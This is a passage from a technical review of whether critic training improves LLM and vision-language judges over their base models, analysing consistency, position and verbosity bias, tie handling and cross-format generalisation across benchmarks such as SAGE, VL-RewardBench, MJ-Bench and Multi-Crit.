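At least among similar models, the choice of base model mattered less than the training. Kim, Shin and colleagues repeated the training from three other 7B models (plain Llama-2, Vicuna and Code-Llama) and got correlations between 0.404 and 0.470 on Vicuna Bench, against 0.457 from Llama-2-Chat. All four belong to the Llama 2 family, so they probably didn't differ much in capability. A bigger difference in base models can outweigh the training. When Kim, Suk and colleagues retested Prometheus 13B against the newer GPT-4, its correlations were 0.492, 0.404 and 0.462 on the three sets, and Mixtral, with no critic training, did better on all three. On FLASK's human scores,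 Prometheus 13B was still slightly ahead of Mixtral (0.449 against 0.420).

### Choosing the better answer

Kim, Shin and colleagues also tested whether Prometheus agrees with people about which of two answers is better. The judge scored each answer separately, without a reference answer, and the answer with the higher score was taken as its choice. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, agreement rose from 73.8% for Llama-2-Chat 13B to 79.2% for Prometheus 13B. On 3,360 human comparisons from MT-Bench, where ties were allowed, it rose from 52.3% to 57.7%. Position bias can't explain these gains, since the judge never saw the two answers together.

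The first gain, 5.4 points on 221 pairs, is only 12 pairs. The honesty questions account for all 12, because the gains and losses in the other groups cancel out.

Prometheus 2 receives both answers at once. The table gives its agreement with human preferences, excluding ties. Auto-J Eval is a set of human comparisons made for testing Auto-J, another critic-tuned judge.

| Base model → judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval |
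| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct → Prometheus2-7b | 67.4% → 74.7% | 63.8% → 70.8% | 60.9% → 75.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct → Prometheus2-8x7b | 77.4% → 85.5% | 71.4% → 72.0% | 73.5% → 80.0% |

Kim, Suk and colleagues ran this test once per pair, so a judge that only became more consistent would not score higher if the better answer came first half the time. The gains therefore suggest that the judges got better at predicting human preferences. The base model may already have had some of that ability, if its position bias was strong enough to override judgments it could otherwise have made. The judges may also have learned preferences that people share for bad reasons, such as a liking for longer answers.

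The gains are uneven. Mixtral improved by only half a point on MT-Bench. Training lowered Mistral's accuracy on that benchmark from 53.8% to 50.5% when Kim, Suk and colleagues included the ties and had the judges score the answers separately, counting equal scores as a tie.

They also checked whether a judge is as accurate when it scores answers separately as when it compares them directly. Depending on the benchmark, the difference was 0.5 to 7.5 points for Prometheus2-7b and 7.2 to 28.9 points for GPT-4. Kim, Suk and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but they give no figures for untrained Mistral or Mixtral in this comparison, so it's unclear whether training made the difference small. The measure is also weak, because a judge could be right on 75% of pairs in both formats and still give different verdicts on up to half of them.

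### Repeated scoring

One test in the Prometheus 2 paper is only about consistency. Kim, Suk and colleagues had each model score the same answers three times with random sampling, then measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level).

| Base model → judge | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B → Prometheus 7B | 0.36 → 0.60 | 0.26 → 0.54 | 0.44 → 0.60 |
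| Llama-2-Chat 13B → Prometheus 13B | 0.20 → 0.57 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct → Prometheus2-7b | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct → Prometheus2-8x7b | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.79 |

They conclude that training improves consistency only slightly and that starting from a large model is important. This conclusion fits the bottom two rows better than the top two. The three smaller base models start far apart and end up almost level, as one would expect if training rather than the base model determined how repeatable a small judge is. The trained Mixtral judge is more repeatable than the others on all three sets, and untrained Mixtral was already more repeatable than the three smaller trained judges on MT-Bench and FLASK.

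A judge can be biased even if its scores are repeatable or its preferences are transitive. Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. On pairs like those used in training, transitivity rose from 87.1% to 97.6% for Mistral and from 90.5% to 96.8% for Mixtral.

### SAGE: consistency without reference labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested six critic-tuned judges and their base models for consistency. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions from RewardBench 2 (a benchmark for judges) and logs of real chatbot conversations. Each question has six answers. In the easy set, six models of very different strength wrote the answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality. Judging the hard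 set resembles scoring several attempts by one model during training.

Six answers make 15 pairs, and the judge sees each pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. Let yᵢⱼ be the verdict when answer i comes first and j second: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge always has yᵢⱼ = −yⱼᵢ. The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs for which this fails:

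IPI = (number of pairs with yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ) / 15

If a judge gives conflicting verdicts on 9 of the 15 pairs, its IPI for that question is 9/15 = 0.6.

The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), concerns the whole set of verdicts. A coherent judge's verdicts should fit some ranking of the six answers, possibly with ties. TOV is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that someone would have to change to make them fit:

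TOV = min over all rankings of (number of verdicts that disagree with the ranking)

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, regardless of which answer it sees first, and otherwise ranks the answers coherently. Its IPI is 0, because swapping the answers never changes a verdict. Its TOV is 2, because one of the three preferences must be reversed in both orders to remove the cycle. A judge that always picks the first answer has an IPI of 1 and a TOV of 15, because one verdict must change in each of the 15 pairs.

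Feng and colleagues report both measures as averages over all questions, and lower scores are better. The results are quite stable; when they ran two untrained models ten times each, the standard deviation of the IPI was below 0.003.

In practice, TOV adds little to IPI. Every inconsistent pair requires at least one change, so TOV can't be less than 15 times the IPI. For Prometheus-7B-v2.0 (the same judge as Prometheus2-7b) on the hard set, that minimum is 8.9 and the actual TOV is 9.5. For the critic-tuned judges and their base models, TOV is always less than 1 above the minimum, so nearly all of it comes from verdicts that change with the order.

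### What training did to consistency

The table shows results before and after critic training. M-Prometheus is a multilingual successor to Prometheus 2, Skywork-Critic is a judge that compares answers, and JudgeLRM is a judge trained with reinforcement learning.

| Base model → judge | Hard IPI | Hard TOV | Easy IPI | Easy TOV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B → M-Prometheus-3B | 0.687 → 0.490 | 11.2 → 7.7 | 0.530 → 0.245 | 8.1 → 3.7 |
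| Qwen2.5-3B → JudgeLRM-3B | 0.687 → 0.757 | 11.2 → 11.5 | 0.530 → 0.515 | 8.1 → 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → M-Prometheus-7B | 0.815 → 0.528 | 12.4 → 8.2 | 0.429 → 0.213 | 6.5 → 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → JudgeLRM-7B | 0.815 → 0.643 | 12.4 → 10.3 | 0.429 → 0.369 | 6.5 → 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B → Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | 0.765 → 0.592 | 11.6 → 9.5 | 0.399 → 0.368 | 6.0 → 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.573 → 0.440 | 8.9 → 6.6 | 0.221 → 0.125 | 3.4 → 1.9 |

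The base models are all instruction-tuned. The Prometheus row compares the judge with a close relative, not its exact starting checkpoint, because Feng and colleagues list Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.3, while Kim, Suk and colleagues trained the judge from version 0.2.

Five of the six judges are more consistent than their base models on the hard set, and all six are on the easy set. The improvement varies a lot. M-Prometheus-7B roughly halves its base model's IPI on the easy set, while Prometheus-7B-v2.0 lowers it by only 8%. On the easy safety questions, Prometheus-7B-v2.0 is less consistent than its base model, Mistral, with an IPI of 0.337 against 0.226.

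These results count against the strict claim that a judge is only as good as its base model, at least for consistency. M-Prometheus and JudgeLRM were trained from the same two Qwen models, yet M-Prometheus is far more consistent at both sizes. The training data and method must account for most of that difference. Training also narrowed the consistency gap between the two M-Prometheus models, from 0.128 for their base models to 0.038 on the hard set and from 0.101 to 0.032 on the easy set. The base model still seems to matter, since Skywork-Critic-8B, the most consistent of the six judges on both sets, was trained from the most consistent base model.

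### How much inconsistency is position bias

Like any flip rate, IPI counts flips from random guessing as well as from position bias, but guessing alone can't raise its expected value above 2/3. If the order has no effect, the judge prefers one answer with probability p, prefers the other with probability q and declares a tie with probability t in both orders. It then repeats its verdict with probability p² + q² + t², which is at least 1/3 and reaches that minimum when all three verdicts are equally likely. For a judge that never declares a tie, the limit on expected IPI is 1/2.

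On the hard set, the two Qwen models and Mistral have IPIs above 2/3, so their verdicts must depend on the order of the answers. After training, every judge except JudgeLRM-3B has an IPI below 2/3. This is reasonable evidence that critic training weakens position bias, and it agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding of a fall in how often Prometheus2-7b picks the first answer on JudgeBench.

Some bias may remain. Prometheus-7B-v2.0's training data contained no ties, and if the model never declared one, its IPI of 0.592 would still require some effect of order. A judge that flipped a coin for every verdict, without ties, would have an IPI of 0.5. Only M-Prometheus-3B and Skywork-Critic-8B do better than that on the hard set, and M-Prometheus-3B does so only barely.

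For comparison, Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level annotators judge a sample of 50 questions, with a different person judging each order of a pair. The annotators' IPI was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set. These figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order, yet the hard-set figure is still lower than that of every critic-tuned judge.

### Why JudgeLRM-3B got worse

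Feng and colleagues blame JudgeLRM-3B's decline on biases in its training data, the 100,000 examples in JudgeLM-100K. They suggest that the 7B version reasons well enough to cope with flawed labels, while the 3B version overfits to them. In one training example, the question is whether eating too many eggs can upset the stomach. The answer "no" gets a score of 2, and a jumble of unrelated questions about dogs and pillowcases gets a 4. In another, a good article title gets a 10, and so does a similar title followed by pages of irrelevant text.

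These labels are plainly bad, and Feng and colleagues see verbosity bias in them, but verbosity bias would not make a judge inconsistent. If JudgeLRM-3B had learned to prefer the longer answer, it would pick the same answer in both orders and its IPI would fall. Noisy labels could still do harm if the model learned so little about quality from them that it relied on answer position instead. Three hand-picked examples don't show how common such labels are, and in the third the shorter answer gets the higher score.

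The decline is also limited to some kinds of question. On the hard set, JudgeLRM-3B's IPI rose from 0.758 to 0.909 on factual questions and from 0.795 to 0.930 on questions testing whether an answer stays on topic. It fell slightly on mathematics and safety. An IPI above 0.9 is close to that of a judge that always picks the same slot. A mismatch in format may have contributed, because both answers in the JudgeLM-100K examples have a score from 1 to 10, whereas under SAGE's standard prompt the judge has to pick a winner or declare a tie.

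### Newer models without critic training

Feng and colleagues also ran SAGE on 13 general-purpose models. On the hard set, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from 2025, had an IPI of 0.388, lower than any of the six critic-tuned judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.250.

This suggests that a newer small model can be a more consistent judge than an older one with critic training. But it doesn't show that critic training is less effective than a better base model, because the models differ in too many other ways. For example, Alibaba could have included examples of evaluation when it tuned Qwen3-4B. Comparing the two effects would require giving Qwen3-4B the same critic training as M-Prometheus and measuring how far its IPI falls.

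The advantage also disappears on the easy set, where Skywork-Critic-8B (0.125) and Qwen3-4B (0.126) score nearly the same. Even on the hard set, Skywork-Critic-8B is more consistent than several much larger models released around the same time or later, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.440 against 0.460). OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat is about as consistent as Skywork-Critic-8B on the hard set (0.436) and less consistent on the easy set (0.143).

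The prompt can matter as much as critic training. Under SAGE's standard prompt, the judge gives an explanation before its verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, the hard-set IPI of Qwen3-30B rose from 0.413 to 0.649, a larger change than critic training made for Prometheus-7B-v2.0. The IPI of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.467 to 0.349.

In another experiment, a judge wrote one rubric for each question and then applied it to every pair of answers, which lowered IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair, which they call situational preference. If so, prompting alone may provide some of the consistency that judges like Prometheus gain from training on explicit rubrics.

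### Consistent but wrong

The main weakness of IPI and TOV is that a judge can get a perfect score on both by following a bad rule. A judge that always prefers the longer answer scores 0 on both, as long as no two answers have the same length. A judge that declares every pair a tie also scores 0 on both. If critic training had replaced a judge's position bias with verbosity bias, its SAGE scores would have improved.

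Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is nonetheless a good guide to accuracy. Two contradictory verdicts can't both be right, so TOV is a lower limit on the number of errors. Across the 13 general-purpose models, the rank correlation between IPI and the error rate on RewardBench 2 was 0.89. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce such a correlation even if neither caused the other. None of the 13 models is critic-tuned, and critic training could raise consistency without raising accuracy, so we can't use the correlation to estimate how much more accurate M-Prometheus is than Qwen2.5.

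Settling the question of verbosity bias would take a direct test, such as giving a critic-tuned judge and its base model the same answers alongside padded copies. SAGE has no such test. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has a suitable design but lacks the judges needed for this comparison. It contains human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and each judge compared the pairs in both orders. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the human annotators did.

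All twelve are general-purpose models, so Mikhailov and colleagues provide no evidence about critic training. They did test Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the model families behind M-Prometheus-7B, JudgeLRM-7B and Skywork-Critic-8B, so adding those three judges would give the missing comparison. That comparison would need to account for format errors. When asked for verdicts on five criteria at once, Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable verdict only 73.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74.3%. The benchmark's agreement scores count unreadable verdicts as errors, so a critic-tuned version could score higher just by answering in the right format.

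## Image-and-text judges compared with their own base models

A judge of answers about images has to interpret the image as well as the answers, so it can fail in ways that a text judge can't. The fullest evidence on whether critic training helps comes from LLaVA-Critic, which Xiong and colleagues compared with the LLaVA-OneVision checkpoints it was trained from, at 7 and 72 billion parameters. They also trained versions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 8B LLaVA-NeXT.

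### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

In the main pointwise test, the judges scored 14,174 answers that 13 models gave to questions from seven benchmarks. The reference scores come from GPT-4o, LLaVA-Critic's teacher. GPT-4o is also one of the 13 models, so a judge can do better on the test by copying any preference GPT-4o has for its own answers.

The human labels come from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark whose tasks and prompts were not in LLaVA-Critic's training data. The table shows results before and after training. The first two columns of figures are correlations with the human scores, and the last two are the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the annotators.

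| Base model of LLaVA-Critic | GPT-4o's scores | Human scores | Human choices, with ties | Human choices, without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | not reported | 0.158 → 0.228 | 43.9% → 52.8% | 57.6% → 65.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.273 → 0.713 | 0.198 → 0.272 | 46.1% → 54.7% | 58.6% → 67.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 → 0.732 | 0.151 → 0.314 | 42.6% → 55.6% | 55.0% → 68.9% |
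| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 → 0.754 | 0.287 → 0.393 | 51.3% → 57.8% | 70.1% → 71.5% |

Training almost erases the advantage of a larger base model when the judges are measured against the teacher's scores. The 72B model's lead over the 7B model shrinks from 0.270 to 0.022. Against human scores, the lead shrinks much less, from 0.136 to 0.079.

Part of the gain probably comes from the trained judge varying its scores more. Xiong and colleagues observed that LLaVA-OneVision often gives nearly everything the same verdict, such as a 6 on one benchmark or a tie on another. Constant scores don't separate good answers from bad ones, so the correlation stays low however well the model can interpret the answers. On detailed image descriptions, the correlation with GPT-4o was 0.056 for the 7B base model and 0.735 for the trained judge. Training a judge to vary its scores would help even if its ability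 to interpret images didn't improve. Correlation also doesn't measure whether training made the judge harsher, because subtracting two points from every score leaves it unchanged.

Training improved the 72B model's agreement with human preferences only slightly. Xiong and colleagues had the judges compare 2,000 pairs of answers from WildVision Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers about images. Counting ties, agreement with the voters rose from 53.1% to 59.6% for the 7B model, but only from 59.4% to 60.5% for the 72B model, a difference of about 22 pairs. With ties excluded, the trained 72B judge agreed with the voters 73.6% of the time, about as often as its teacher, GPT-4o (73.4%).

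On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the 72B model gained 6.5 points with ties included but only 1.4 without them. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning when to call a tie. Without ties, its agreement with people fell on five of the benchmark's 14 sources, including chart questions (from 57.0% to 52.8%).

The extra training data made little difference to agreement with people on this benchmark. The earlier version of LLaVA-Critic-7B, trained on less than half the data, had a correlation of 0.312 with human scores, compared with 0.314 for the full version. In pairwise comparisons without ties, it agreed with people 67.5% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the full version.

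Training on pointwise data alone raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's agreement on pairs from 55.0% to 66.4%, slightly more than training on pairwise data alone (65.9%). However, about 16,500 of the "pointwise" examples use prompts that show two answers, one of them from a fixed reference model. The judge had therefore practised comparing answers, so the gain isn't clear evidence that skill carries over from one format to the other.

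### One dataset, several base models

LLaVA-OneVision-7B was the worst judge of the three smaller base models on every human measure in the table, and the best after training. A model's judging score before training is evidently a poor guide to how good a judge it can become. Its general ability may be a better guide, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores 80.8 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scores only 64.3.

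Prometheus-Vision also started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it can be compared with LLaVA-Critic's version of that model to see the effect of the critique data. Its scores had a correlation of 0.213 with human scores, close to the 0.228 that LLaVA-1.5-7B reached when trained on LLaVA-Critic's data. Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B on LLaVA-Critic's data instead gave 0.314. For scoring single answers, then, the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between these two datasets. The data mattered a great deal for comparing answers, since Prometheus-Vision could not follow the pairwise prompt at all.

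Critic training did not make the models better at visual tasks in general. MMBench scores fell by 1.5 points for the 7B model and 1.1 for the 72B model, and scores on MMStar, another multiple-choice test, fell by 2.8 and 1.9. Both models improved on MME, a test of perception and reasoning, and on most open-ended chat benchmarks. However, GPT models grade those chat benchmarks, and LLaVA-Critic was trained on GPT-4o's evaluations of answers.

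Xiong and colleagues also used the judges to train another model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote five answers to each question, a judge ranked them, and the model learned to prefer the best to the worst. LLaVA-Critic-7B was only slightly better for this purpose than the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on five of six benchmarks, where the untrained judge produced between 82% and 95% of the improvement that LLaVA-Critic did. On the other benchmark, describing videos, the untrained judge produced only about a sixth of the improvement.

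The untrained judge may have done so well because ranking in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position. If so, some of LLaVA-Critic's advantage in ordinary use comes from weaker position bias, and users can get that part of the advantage without training by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often either judge changes its verdict after a swap, which would have tested this directly.

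### VL-RewardBench: a gain that starts below chance

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, report what looks like the clearest success for critic training. Their benchmark asks the judge to pick the better answer in each of 1,250 pairs of answers about images. They tested two critics trained from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. One scored each answer separately and got 52.9%, a gain of 14.7 points over the base model. The other compared the answers directly and got 47.4%, a gain of 9.2 points. Both results imply a base model score of 38.2%.

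Chance on this benchmark is 50%. The pairwise critic scored below that, and the pointwise critic scored 2.9 points above it. A judge could also go from 38.2% to 47.4% by replacing 78% of its verdicts with coin flips.

The base model scores below chance because of how Li and colleagues chose the pairs. For the 749 pairs about hallucination (claims that the image does not support) and the 183 general ones, they had four small models judge a large pool and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. One of the four, LLaVA-OneVision-7B-si, was a sibling of the base model. People then removed mislabelled and ambiguous cases. The 318 reasoning pairs did not go through this filter.

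| LLaVA-OneVision-7B on | Pairs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 183 | 32.2% |
| Hallucination | 749 | 20.1% |
| Reasoning | 318 | 57.1% |

These three accuracies average 36.5%. The base score of 38.2% is probably the same kind of average, taken only over the pairs for which Li and colleagues could extract scores from the pointwise critic.

Position bias can't explain the 20.1%. The judge saw each pair five times, with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict counted. A judge that always picks the first answer would be right about half the time, so position bias pulls the score towards 50%. Even if every correct verdict on hallucination pairs came from position bias, about as many wrong ones would have too, so position could have decided only about 40% of the pairs. On the other 60%, the model consistently preferred the wrong answer because of something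 in the answers. It's unlikely to be their length, because the better answers in the benchmark are about as long as the worse ones.

The majority vote also makes a consistent error look larger. If a judge has a one-third chance of being right each time it sees a pair, the majority vote is right on only 21% of pairs. This may explain why Qwen2-VL-72B and some other models got worse when Li and colleagues gave them more votes.

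Format failures are also unlikely to explain much of the base model's low score. It reached 57.1% on the reasoning pairs under the same kind of prompt, which it couldn't have done if many of its verdicts there had been unreadable. But the pointwise critic's gain could come from the change of format as well as from training, because the base model apparently judged the answers in pairs. The right comparison for that critic would be an untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B that scored the answers separately.

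Most of the gains are on the filtered pairs. The pairwise critic scored 60.0% on reasoning, only about three points above the base model, which is roughly nine more correct pairs if it judged all 318. If its 47.4% score is an average over the three categories, it averaged about 41% on the other two, compared with the base model's 26% on the full set. The pointwise critic scored 9.1 points higher than the pairwise critic on hallucination but lower on reasoning.

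The pointwise critic seems to have stopped making some errors that are common among small models. A judge can improve on pairs selected for related models' mistakes just by making different mistakes, but if that fully explained the gain, other models outside the filter should also score near 50%. Most small ones score lower. Phi-3.5-Vision averaged 35.7%, Molmo-7B 39.7% and InternVL2-8B 45.2%, all without critic training. The pointwise critic's 52.9% is close to the 53.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model, although the two figures may not cover the same pairs.

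This result and LLaVA-Critic's improvement on WildVision, where the 7B base model was already above chance, suggest that the trained judges are somewhat better at telling good answers from bad. But 14.7 points is a poor estimate of the improvement on ordinary questions. Li and colleagues found that judges do much better on randomly chosen pairs, with the Gemini models scoring above 95%.

### MJ-Bench: a lower score that comes from ties

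Prometheus-Vision appears to do worse than its base model in *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), but most of the difference depends on how ties are counted. The benchmark tests how well judges evaluate images that a model has generated from a written prompt. Each judge scored two images separately, and the higher-scoring image counted as its choice if the difference exceeded a threshold. The tests covered whether the images matched the prompt ("alignment"), were safe, and were free of distortion and blur ("artifact").

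The table compares LLaVA-1.5 with Prometheus-Vision at each size. Chen, Du and colleagues report accuracy with ties counted as errors and with ties dropped. The last column, derived from those two figures, estimates the accuracy if a coin flip settled each tie.

| LLaVA-1.5 → Prometheus-Vision | Ties as errors | Ties dropped | Ties settled by coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, alignment | 22.0% → 18.8% | 50.8% → 63.9% | 50% → 54% |
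| 7B, safety | 24.8% → 7.1% | 50.2% → 58.8% | 50% → 51% |
| 7B, artifact | 12.4% → 23.4% | 51.6% → 67.7% | 50% → 56% |
| 13B, alignment | 10.3% → 11.8% | 51.9% → 64.3% | 50% → 53% |
| 13B, safety | 30.7% → 3.6% | 60.7% → 71.4% | 55% → 51% |
| 13B, artifact | 23.3% → 8.7% | 61.2% → 67.9% | 54% → 52% |

The trained judge scores lower than its base model in four of the six comparisons when ties count as errors, but higher in all six when ties are dropped. The untrained 7B model is right on almost exactly half of the pairs it decides, so it is guessing, and when ties count as errors, guessing more often raises its score.

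Dropping ties has the opposite fault, because it rewards a judge for deciding only the easy pairs. Prometheus-Vision-13B gave the two images scores too close to separate on about 95% of the safety pairs, so its 71.4% accuracy is based on only about 5% of them. Settling ties by coin flip is fairer to both judges. On that measure, training helped the 7B model a little on all three tests, and helped the 13B model on alignment but hurt it on the other two. These figures also need some caution, because for a few other judges, such as Qwen-VL-Chat, the published accuracy is lower with ties dropped than with ties counted as errors, which is impossible if both figures describe the same verdicts.

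The task is also a poor fit for Prometheus-Vision, which learned to grade written answers but here has to grade the image itself. Its ranking against LLaVA-1.5-7B depends on the scoring scale too. On alignment, with ties counted as errors, Prometheus-Vision-7B did worse than LLaVA-1.5-7B on all four numerical scales that Chen, Du and colleagues tried. With five verbal grades from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding", which are closer to the rubrics in its training, it scored 28.7% and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 5.3%. Because the ranking reverses when the scale changes, it is weak evidence of how well either model understands images.

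MJ-Bench also tests bias directly. The judge is given pictures of people who differ in age, race, gender and other traits, and scores how likely each person is to have a given occupation or field of study. An unbiased judge should give them all the same score. One measure is the share of picture pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold. It fell from 83.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 49.5% for Prometheus-Vision-7B, and from 69.7% to 66.3% for the 13B models.

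Two other measures got worse, but they depend on how harshly the judge scores. One is 1 − σ/μ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and μ is their mean. With σ = 1, a judge whose scores average 8 gets 0.875, and a judge whose scores average 2 gets 0.5, although the scores are equally spread out. The threshold measure doesn't have this problem, so the 7B result is evidence that training made the judge more sensitive to who is in the picture. The judge could also have become more sensitive to traces of the image editing that Chen, Du and colleagues used to create the variations. A judge that gives every picture the same score gets a perfect score on all three measures.

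### Multi-Crit: separate criteria

An overall preference can hide what a judge is responding to. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led the work on LLaVA-Critic, therefore uses human comparisons of two answers on one criterion at a time. For open-ended questions, the criteria are completeness, visual grounding (whether the answer refers to what the image shows), absence of hallucination, expressiveness and clarity. Another five apply to reasoning. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 labels, and for 315 of the prompts different criteria favour different answers.

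The judge also considers one criterion at a time. Three measures combine its verdicts:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge is right about every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with a conflict on which the judge gives different verdicts for at least one pair of conflicting criteria.
- The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both verdicts right.

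A judge that ignores the criterion and always picks the same answer scores 0 on the last two measures, even if its overall judgment is good. A judge that guesses at random between the two answers for each criterion has an expected conflict matching rate of 25%. Its pluralistic accuracy would be about 10%, since the prompts have 3.4 labelled criteria on average.

| LLaVA-OneVision-7B → LLaVA-Critic-7B | Open-ended | Reasoning |
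| --- | --- | --- |
| Pluralistic accuracy | 11.5% → 11.7% | 9.5% → 13.5% |
| Trade-off sensitivity | 37.9% → 43.2% | 51.4% → 50.5% |
| Conflict matching rate | 12.8% → 14.2% | 17.1% → 22.4% |
| Average accuracy per criterion | 50.6% → 45.7% | 44.7% → 47.2% |
| Accuracy on hallucination | 43.1% → 29.8% | 29.3% → 43.1% |

Critic training leaves LLaVA-OneVision-7B close to chance and lowers its average accuracy per criterion on open-ended questions. Xiong, Ge and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard. They removed every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about overall quality, and for reasoning they kept only pairs in which both answers were correct or both were wrong. The benchmark therefore leaves out pairs with obvious differences in quality, which LLaVA-Critic judges better than its base model does.

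The most worrying result is the fall in accuracy on hallucination in open-ended answers. At 29.8%, LLaVA-Critic usually picks the answer that people found less accurate. Its accuracy on completeness rose from 53.2% to 56.9%, while its accuracy on clarity fell from 52.3% to 44.1%. We would expect this pattern if training had taught it to favour detailed answers whatever the criterion, because an answer that mentions more things has more chances to get one wrong. The reasoning results fit this explanation less well because accuracy on hallucination rose there, although the percentages suggest a total of only 58 labels, which would make the gain about eight verdicts.

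Three other fine-tuned judges, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, became better at judging visual grounding in both halves of the benchmark. UnifiedReward-7B's accuracy on this criterion rose from 46.9% to 64.2% in the reasoning half. But its trade-off sensitivity fell from 66.1% to 22.0%, so it more often gave the same verdict regardless of what it was judging. This bias isn't visible in its average accuracy on reasoning, which rose from 55.3% to 59.5%.

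Xiong, Ge and colleagues blame the training data, which has a single overall preference for each pair and a narrow range of prompts. If every training pair has one overall winner, a judge can keep its loss low without using the criterion in the prompt. Prometheus-style data has a stated rubric for each example, so training on it might work better, but they did not test this.

### How agreement can rise along with bias

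Most of these comparisons score a judge by its agreement with labels from people or GPT-4o, which have biases of their own. If voters chose the longer of two answers 65% of the time, a judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with them on 65% of pairs without looking at the image. That would beat the 64.0% that the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B reached on WildVision, excluding ties. If training moved a judge towards this rule, both its agreement and its verbosity bias would rise. A judge that overcame a bias it shared with the voters might agree with them less often.

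It is unknown whether LLaVA-Critic has moved in that direction. Xiong and colleagues give only one before-and-after example from using it to train another model, and there the answer about a picture of the Mona Lisa with a dog's face is twice as long after training. GPT-4o might well prefer the longer version too, and a single example can't show whether the extra length is useful.

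## Whether the training carries over to other formats, criteria and newer models

Many of the gains described so far come from tests that resemble the judges' training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue that the training mostly doesn't help with prompts, criteria and answers that a judge's developers did not plan for. They say that fine-tuning on a single evaluation task turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", meaning a program that sorts inputs into a few labels and is fitted too closely to its training examples. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) make the same claim in the final version of the paper.

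### Four judges on one another's tests

The main experiment runs four critic-tuned judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both. In the table, the first three numeric columns show how often the judge's verdict matches the reference verdict, and the last shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores.

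| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus-13B is the extreme case. It easily beats GPT-4 on its own test, but when it sees two answers from JudgeLM's test in one prompt, it is right only 24.6% of the time. Choosing at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would do better, so it probably gave no usable verdict on many pairs. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on the same pairs rose to 54.2%, so the prompt format accounted for about 30 points of the failure. Ties may explain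 some of the remaining gap, since a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give both answers the same score. On Auto-J's test, which has human labels, scoring the answers separately gave 47.8%, better than JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5.

Performance drops less when the data changes but the format stays the same. JudgeLM does almost as well on PandaLM's test as PandaLM itself. But its advantage over GPT-3.5 shrinks from 9.8 points on its own test to 3.8 on PandaLM's and 2.6 on Auto-J's, so part of what it learned was specific to its own data.

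This comparison shows that trained judges do worse than GPT-4 on unfamiliar formats, but it includes none of their base models. A trained judge can do badly on such a format and still do better than its base model.

### A small classifier with the same errors

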